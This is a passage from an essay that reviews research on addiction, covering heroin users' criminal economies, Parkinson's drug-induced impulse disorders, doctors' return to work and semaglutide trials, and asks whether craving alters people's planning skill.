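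Hogarth also points out that rats usually form habits only when they have a single lever to press. With two levers and two rewards, they generally keep planning, and people nearly always have alternatives. Vandaele and Ahmed (2020), in *Habit, choice and addiction*, tried to reconcile this with habit theory. Ahmed's laboratory had found that habits can persist even when rats have a choice. *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* describes how thirsty rats that could choose between cocaine and water came to prefer water, and kept choosing it after they had drunk their fill. Hogarth's argument from choice is therefore not decisive, although in this case the habit kept the rats away from the drug. Vandaele and Ahmed also think that the laboratory concept of habit translates poorly to human addiction.

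### Making a living on heroin

Supporting a heroin habit takes a lot of planning, unlike choosing between tobacco and chocolate. Earlier fieldwork in four poor New York neighbourhoods had portrayed heroin users as busy people with a full-time economic career, not people simply escaping into euphoria. Edward Preble, one of the researchers who did most to develop this picture, knew many heroin users in East Harlem and later helped to run a much more detailed study there.

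Johnson, Goldstein and colleagues (1983) hired former heroin users with good reputations on the street to find participants for *The Economic Behavior of Street Opiate Users*. They interviewed 201 people repeatedly at a storefront in Harlem, asking what they had earned, spent and stolen each day and what drugs they had taken. Daily heroin users made over $11,000 a year in cash from crime, while those who used heroin no more than two days a week made less than $5,000.

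For crimes other than drug dealing, the daily users earned more only because they were active on more days. They committed no more crimes per day than the others and made no more money per crime. Heavier use was therefore associated with more effort, but with neither more skill nor visibly less. We might expect less skill if heroin quickly ruined people's ability to steal. But the causation could run the other way, because only people who could work that often may have been able to afford heroin every day.

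Johnson says in *Taking Care of Business*, a 1986 book summary, that few American entrepreneurs have more drive than heroin users. Their work often took coordination. For example, a "cop man" carried money and drugs between a buyer and a dealer who rarely met. Yet the average crime brought in just $35, and users lived close to poverty despite making about $8,000 in cash and $4,000 worth of drugs a year from crime. Most were poor enough to qualify for government support but seemed unable to apply for it.

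Someone who could arrange a drug deal but not fill in a welfare form would fit the partial view, if the new aim had preserved only the skills it needed. But over 60% of the participants had left high school early and very few had a home of their own, so many might have struggled with the forms before they tried heroin.

Researchers who interviewed 30 long-term heroin users around Wilmington, Delaware, for 10 to 25 hours each gave a more flattering picture. They concluded that the users were skilled and successful criminal entrepreneurs, whose main "hustle" required technical, social and intuitive skills. Most users had come to focus on fewer kinds of crime as their drug use became stable, and the routine helped control their habit. But 24 of the 30 were in custody or under community supervision, so they had not avoided arrest.

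Whether heroin redirected these skills depends on when people learned them. *Drugs-Crime Connections* (Faupel and Klockars, 1987) used life histories of heroin users to examine whether the cost of the drug pushes people into crime. A shop assistant who starts using heroin and turns out to be good at shoplifting has probably reused some of what she knew about shops, whereas a burglar who starts using heroin was already stealing and has only changed what he spends the money on.

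### Who is missing from the street studies

People who were doing badly were less likely to take part in these studies. Johnson and colleagues left out 37 people who had provided fewer than 33 days of information, and some of them may have been too ill or disorganised to come back. We can check how much this matters by supposing that the 201 who stayed made an average of $12,000 a year from crime, while the 37 made only $4,000:

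*(201 × 12,000 + 37 × 4,000) ÷ (201 + 37) ≈ $10,800*

The average would fall by only about 10%. A bigger problem is that the recruiters never met some users, including those who were in hospital, too sick to go out or already dead. Users who plan badly may die before anyone can interview them.

The studies also missed people who were doing well. Recruiters looked for people who spent most of their time on the street and routinely committed crimes. Johnson and colleagues warned that their findings could not be generalised even to other opiate users in New York. *Variations in the Accomplishment of Persistent Heroin Use in Wales* notes that researchers know much less about how some long-term heroin users manage to lead stable lives.

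Researchers recruiting drug users on the street would not have found the surgeon William Halsted. According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, colleagues at Johns Hopkins who knew of his addiction gave him only a minor post at first, but he worked so brilliantly that he soon became chief of surgery. His colleague William Osler assumed he had given up morphine, because it didn't seem possible to take it and do so much. About six months after the promotion, Osler saw him have a severe chill and realised he was still taking it.

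Halsted's case suggests that addiction doesn't always destroy a difficult skill. It doesn't show that skills survive a change of aim, because he presumably still wanted to be a good surgeon. Morphine gave him another aim to pursue alongside surgery, as religion did for some of von Braun's engineers. He was also exceptionally able, and might have operated better without the drug.

### Damage from the drug or from the new aim

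Many people who use drugs heavily do worse than others on tests of learning and self-control. In the experiment reported by Science in the Classroom, the cocaine users were slower to learn which responses earned points and less successful at avoiding shocks. They also did worse on a separate test of working memory and self-restraint. In other experiments, drug users learned which of two options gave the better reward as well as other people did, but had more trouble switching when the rewards were reversed. Hogarth notes that this could reflect inflexible thinking or just a lack of engagement.

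If an addicted person plans poorly, the drug may have harmed their brain, or they may have planned poorly before they ever took it. The co-shaping view suggests a third explanation, that their abilities depended on aims they have given up. Lüscher and colleagues describe evidence for the first two. People who have been addicted for longer have less grey matter in a region at the front of the brain that helps to weigh up rewards, which could be damage from the drug. But a loss of white matter associated with poor self-restraint also appears in siblings of people addicted to stimulants, even when the siblings take no drugs.

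Animal experiments are better at isolating the drug's own effect, because researchers can decide which animals receive it. Giannone and colleagues combined 10 studies of 404 rats and mice, about half of which had been exposed to alcohol, often by breathing it as vapour. In most of the tests, the animals worked for food or something sweet. When the reward lost its value, both groups worked less for it, but the animals exposed to alcohol cut back less. In an experiment by Giannone's group, exposed rats also made more mistakes in a maze they had already learned well.

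Alcohol can evidently weaken an animal's planning for food, an aim it had all along. If a heavy drinker becomes worse at his job, we therefore can't assume that wanting alcohol is what made him worse. To separate the two effects in people, we need cases of each without the other:

| | No addiction | Addiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes an opioid** | A patient who takes it as prescribed for pain and doesn't crave it | A person addicted to the same drug |
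| **Takes no drug** | A person with neither | A person addicted to gambling |

Suppose that on a test of planning, pain patients score 5 points lower after two years on an opioid, while people who became addicted at a similar dose score 12 points lower. At most 7 of the 12 points could then be due to the new aim:

*12 − 5 = 7*

Even those 7 points might come from poor sleep, money worries or differences that were there before either group took the drug.

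Gambling is a useful test case because it involves no drug that could damage the brain. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* examines this case. If the reports of weaker planning in gambling disorder hold up, drug damage can't be the whole explanation for weaker planning in addiction. But people who plan poorly may be more likely to become addicted to gambling. To know whether addiction weakened their planning, we would need to know how well they planned before they started gambling.

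### A final aim or a way to feel better

Someone who takes heroin to stop feeling wretched has found a new means to an old aim, since nearly everyone wants to feel less wretched. Their skill at getting heroin would then show only that people can plan for unfamiliar tasks, which Benito's errands also showed.

Hogarth thinks relief is a large part of the explanation. In one experiment, smokers smoked until they wanted no more, then went through a procedure designed to lift or lower their mood. Those in the cheerful group chose tobacco less often than before, while those whose mood got worse chose it more often, even though they had just smoked. Hogarth also lists about 30 studies in which using drugs or alcohol to cope helped explain why people with psychiatric symptoms or a history of abuse had more severe problems. Most of these studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show what caused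 what.

The account of addiction with the best evidence that people plan to get drugs is also the one on which their final aims may not have changed. Addiction is therefore a weaker test of whether goals and skills are separable than it first appears.

Holton and Berridge describe something closer to a new final aim. They argue that the brain's dopamine system produces wanting rather than liking, and that addictive drugs can make people want a drug intensely without enjoying it or expecting to. People don't always take it to avoid withdrawal either, since they often relapse long after withdrawal is over. Someone who craves a drug that brings neither pleasure nor relief doesn't seem to want it as a means to anything else.

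But a craving of this kind may not direct planning as an ordinary aim does. Holton and Berridge say it is more like an intention than a desire to be weighed against others, because it leads fairly directly to action unless the person stops it. Many people also wish they didn't have the craving. The philosopher Pickard calls it "the puzzle of addiction" that people keep using drugs when the harm seems so great compared with the benefits.

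Some people may use heroin for status on the street, companionship, or a sense of meaning and identity, rather than for relief or because of craving. Earlier researchers had described these rewards, according to the research on Welsh users. A man who was bored and ignored before he used heroin may like being good at his hustle, and he too would have found a new means to something he already wanted.

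One way to find out whether someone wants a drug for its own sake is to offer them what they might be seeking from it by other means. A woman who loses interest in heroin once her depression lifts was probably using it for relief, and a man who loses interest after finding work that earns him respect may have wanted the respect. Someone who has both relief and respect but still goes to great lengths to get heroin is more likely to want it for its own sake, and it would be worth testing how skillfully they plan ways to get it.

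## What happens to skill when a craving is started or stopped by treatment

Few addictions begin on a known date, so researchers usually meet addicted people too late to find out how well they planned before. Medical treatment partly solves this problem. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease can cause a strong urge to gamble, and the patient's records show the date of the first dose. Other treatments weaken a long-standing craving. Researchers could therefore compare the same person with and without the craving, although the drug that changes the craving may also affect thinking directly.

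### Urges that begin with a prescription

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, the chemical that Holton and Berridge link to wanting, and patients gradually become slow and stiff. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Some patients who take them develop an impulse control disorder, most often compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. "Compulsive" here means that the patient fails to resist a harmful urge, whether by habit or by choice. One theory of the cause is that a dose that restores movement can be too high for the brain's reward circuits, which the disease damages less.

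The DOMINION study, the largest survey of these disorders, covered more than 3,000 patients. According to a German guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, 14% had a disorder and a third of those had more than one. Broader definitions give higher figures. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients reported at least one behaviour from a list that included excessive devotion to hobbies.

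Corvol and colleagues (2018) later followed patients over time in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*. They found that about 46% of a group with high agonist use developed a disorder within five years. The risk rose with both the dose and the length of treatment, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the agonist. Untreated patients seem no more prone to these urges than anyone else. In one study described in *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients*, 18 of 103 untreated patients screened positive, a rate similar to that of healthy people, and none met the full diagnostic criteria. Together these findings are strong evidence that the drug causes most of the disorders.

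The urges don't always end, however. In *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues followed 78 patients with compulsive behaviours and 71 without for an average of 4.4 years. At the end, 54% of the first group still had these behaviours. Doctors had decided to stop the agonist or cut it by more than half for at most a third of that group, so many patients whose urges lasted may still have been taking it.

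For most patients, the drug probably strengthens a want they already had. Nearly everyone wants food and sex to some degree, and many people enjoy shopping. A retired teacher who had never cared for gambling but now plays slot machines for their own sake would be a better example of someone with a new final aim. But if she is horrified by her losses and gives her bank card to her son, she evidently still wants most of what she wanted before.

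There is slight evidence that patients plan in the service of these urges. The Hospitalist's *Warn patients of risk, then monitor* cautions doctors that some patients deliberately conceal the behaviour, while others lack insight into it. Hiding large gambling losses from a husband takes some ingenuity. It is hard to know how good patients are at concealment, because doctors hear mainly about the attempts that failed.

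### Thinking on the same drug, with and without the urge

Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine drugs without developing compulsive behaviour, so they can serve as a comparison group, like pain patients who take an opioid without craving it. *Impulse Control Disorder in Parkinson's Disease* (Martini, Dal Lago and colleagues, 2018) combined 25 studies of patients taking dopamine drugs, 625 with an impulse control disorder and 938 without one. It excluded studies of people with dementia or drug or alcohol abuse.

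The table shows how much worse the affected patients did, in standard deviations. A negative number would mean that they did better.

| Ability | Average gap | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between two rules | 0.49 | 0.21 to 0.78 |
| Decisions about rewards | 0.42 | 0.02 to 0.82 |
| Holding back a response | 0.23 | −0.12 to 0.59 |
| Working memory | 0.21 | −0.13 to 0.54 |
| Reasoning | 0.21 | −0.14 to 0.56 |
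| Verbal fluency | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.25 |

Only the first two gaps are statistically clear. A gap of 0.49 means the average affected patient did worse than about 69% of unaffected patients. Martini and colleagues concluded that reasoning and memory were relatively spared, but the ranges for both include a loss as large as the one in switching.

The result for decisions is also shaky. It lost statistical significance when the researchers left out any one of four studies. Some of the tests were gambling games, and in another, people chose between a small sum soon and a larger one later. A compulsive gambler may do badly on a gambling game because he enjoys taking risks, in which case the test measures what he wants instead of his skill.

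The gap in switching is harder to dismiss. In the usual test, patients draw a line between numbers and letters in alternating order (1, A, 2, B and so on) as quickly as they can. But these patients may have been slower at this before they took the drug. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* cites research suggesting that people with particular problems in the front of the brain are more likely to develop an impulse control disorder after starting treatment. If so, weak switching may have contributed to the urge.

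Wirth and colleagues did test patients more than once, using a general scale for cognitive decline. At follow-up, 19% of patients who had compulsive behaviours at the start of the study showed decline, compared with 37% of the others. We would expect the opposite if a strong new desire wore down a person's abilities. But younger patients are more likely to develop these disorders, so age could explain some of the difference. The first tests also took place after the urges had begun, so we can't tell from them what changed when the urges started.

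None of the tests that Martini and colleagues analysed was designed to measure planning. Researchers could fill this gap by testing patients' planning before the first dose, while the urge is strong, and again after it fades. This seems feasible, because doctors know in advance who is about to start treatment. At the rate Corvol and colleagues found, about 90 of 200 new patients would develop a disorder within five years. Researchers could use the other 110 to measure how much the disease and the drug affect planning without the urge.

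The test shouldn't depend on how fast patients move. In the study by Wirth and colleagues, 22% of patients with compulsive behaviours began to move more slowly after doctors changed their treatment, compared with 9% of the others. On a timed drawing task, a patient who had just given up both the agonist and gambling might seem to plan worse when only his movements had slowed.

### Doctors who go back to work

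Doctors treated for addiction have demanding jobs, and most American states have a programme that monitors them for years. In *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians*, McLellan, Skipper and colleagues (2008) examined the records of 904 doctors who entered 16 of these programmes between 1995 and 2001. About half had mainly misused alcohol, and just over a third had mainly misused opiates. Most spent around ten weeks in residential treatment, and those who made good progress could return to supervised work about six months after treatment began. Random urine tests then continued for about five years.

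At the five-year point, 631 of the 802 doctors with known outcomes (79%) were licensed and working, 42 of them in non-clinical jobs. Another 87 had lost their licences, 28 had retired and 30 had died. The other 102 doctors had moved out of their programme's area, most of them in good standing. Even if none of those 102 was still working, the share would be

*631 ÷ 904 = 70%*

These doctors had evidently kept enough skill to hold a job, but a licence only shows that a doctor meets a minimum standard. McLellan and colleagues found one recorded case of harm to a patient, from over-prescribing, and warned that less obvious consequences would not appear in the records. They did not measure the quality of the doctors' work, so a surgeon whose patients now took longer to recover would still have counted as a success.

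*The opioid‐impaired provider* says that monitoring programmes are based on the view that addiction need not leave a doctor permanently impaired. High rates of return to work fit that view. *A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions* includes a summary of 19 studies in which 80–90% of participants stayed in practice or returned to it. These rates don't show whether the doctors practised as well as they had before.

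The doctors' final aims probably did not change. Most presumably wanted to practise medicine throughout, as Halsted did. A clean urine test shows that a doctor has not taken the drug recently, but he may still crave it and abstain to keep his licence. According to *Monitoring outcomes of substance use disorder among healthcare professionals in Utah*, 81% of participants in a programme that mainly treated nurses and allied health workers completed it, even though 49% returned to using at some point. People can evidently finish treatment and keep a career while their craving is still strong enough to cause a relapse.

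Researchers could measure skill by extending Huckman and Pisano's method for heart surgeons, comparing a surgeon's results at one hospital before the misuse began, during it and after the return to work. Results from colleagues who took six months off for a different illness would show how much skill fades without practice. To avoid a selection effect, the study would also have to include results from doctors who later dropped out. In the study by McLellan and colleagues, 21% of doctors who failed to complete their programme were still licensed and working after five years, compared with 95% of those who completed it on schedule.

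### Weakening a want by lottery

Semaglutide, a treatment for diabetes and obesity, imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Some people who took drugs of this kind for their weight found they also lost interest in alcohol. Researchers have since tested this effect in randomized trials, which avoid the selection effects present in most studies of converts.

Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, treated 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and wanted help with their drinking. For 26 weeks, half received semaglutide and half a placebo, and everyone was offered talking therapy. A heavy drinking day was one on which a man drank at least 60 grams of alcohol or a woman at least 48.

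| Measure | Placebo | Semaglutide |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinking days out of 30 | Fell from 17 to about 9 | Fell from 17 to about 5 |
| Craving, on a scale of 0 to 30 | Fell by 6.1 | Fell by 9.2 |
| Body weight | Fell by 2.2 kg | Fell by 11.2 kg |
| Cigarettes a day, among 31 smokers | Fell by 1.8 | Fell by 2.5 (no clear difference) |
| Self-rated psychological health | Rose by 1.8 points | Rose by 3.9 points |

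A blood marker of alcohol use fell in the semaglutide group but did not change in the placebo group. The placebo patients may therefore have exaggerated how much they had cut down, which would make the drug's real advantage larger than the patients' reports suggest. Survey answers may be exaggerated in the same way. Gray (2026), in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit*, reports that nearly half of drinkers who started a GLP-1 drug said they cut back within three months, but the Copenhagen patients on placebo said they had cut back too.

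An earlier trial tested lower doses on 48 people who were not trying to drink less. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, found that semaglutide reduced craving and the number of drinks people had on the days they drank, but not the number of days they drank. In a laboratory session, participants could earn money by putting off their first drink for up to 50 minutes, and semaglutide made no clear difference to how long they waited. Hedrih (2026), in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, describes a trial with a similar result, in which people drank as often as before but had fewer heavy drinking days.

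These people still wanted alcohol, but less of it, so their desire for it seems to have weakened while their final aims probably stayed the same. The Copenhagen patients had asked for help, so the drug brought their behaviour closer to an aim they already had.

In Copenhagen, 35% of the semaglutide group also lost their appetite, compared with 15% of the placebo group, and 24% developed an aversion to some foods, compared with 2%. The evidence on smoking is mixed, though the 13 smokers in the trial by Hendershot and colleagues cut down more on semaglutide. The editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* asks whether the benefit comes from changes in the brain's response to reward, from weight loss or from aversion. The cause matters because a man who drinks less only because beer now makes him feel sick may crave it as much as ever. Klausen and colleagues thought nausea was an unlikely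 explanation, because it mostly passed while the effect on drinking continued.

Neither trial's published outcomes include a test of planning or of performance at work, although 79 of the 108 Copenhagen patients had jobs. Hendershot and colleagues did check for symptoms of depression and found no clear effect. A planning test before the first injection and another at the end would have been a small addition. With 54 people in each group, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

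*2.8 × √(2 ÷ 54) = 0.54 standard deviations*

This is slightly more than the gap in switching among Parkinson's patients, so a trial of this size could miss a modest change in skill. According to *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, most clinical studies of addiction have covered alcohol and nicotine, but trials for addiction to other drugs are under way, and their results could be combined if they all used the same test.

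If people on semaglutide planned better, though, the reason might be that they were drinking less. Testing the drug's effect on appetite instead would avoid this problem, because food isn't intoxicating. Suppose that restaurant cooks who love eating volunteer for a trial of semaglutide for weight loss, and those who get the drug lose much of their interest in food but keep doing the same job. If cooks have to want food to notice that a sauce needs salt, blind tasters should rate the dishes of cooks on the drug lower than before, while ratings for cooks on placebo should hold steady. A bonus for good ratings would help show whether the cooks had lost the skill or just stopped bothering. The second tasting would have to wait until any nausea had passed.
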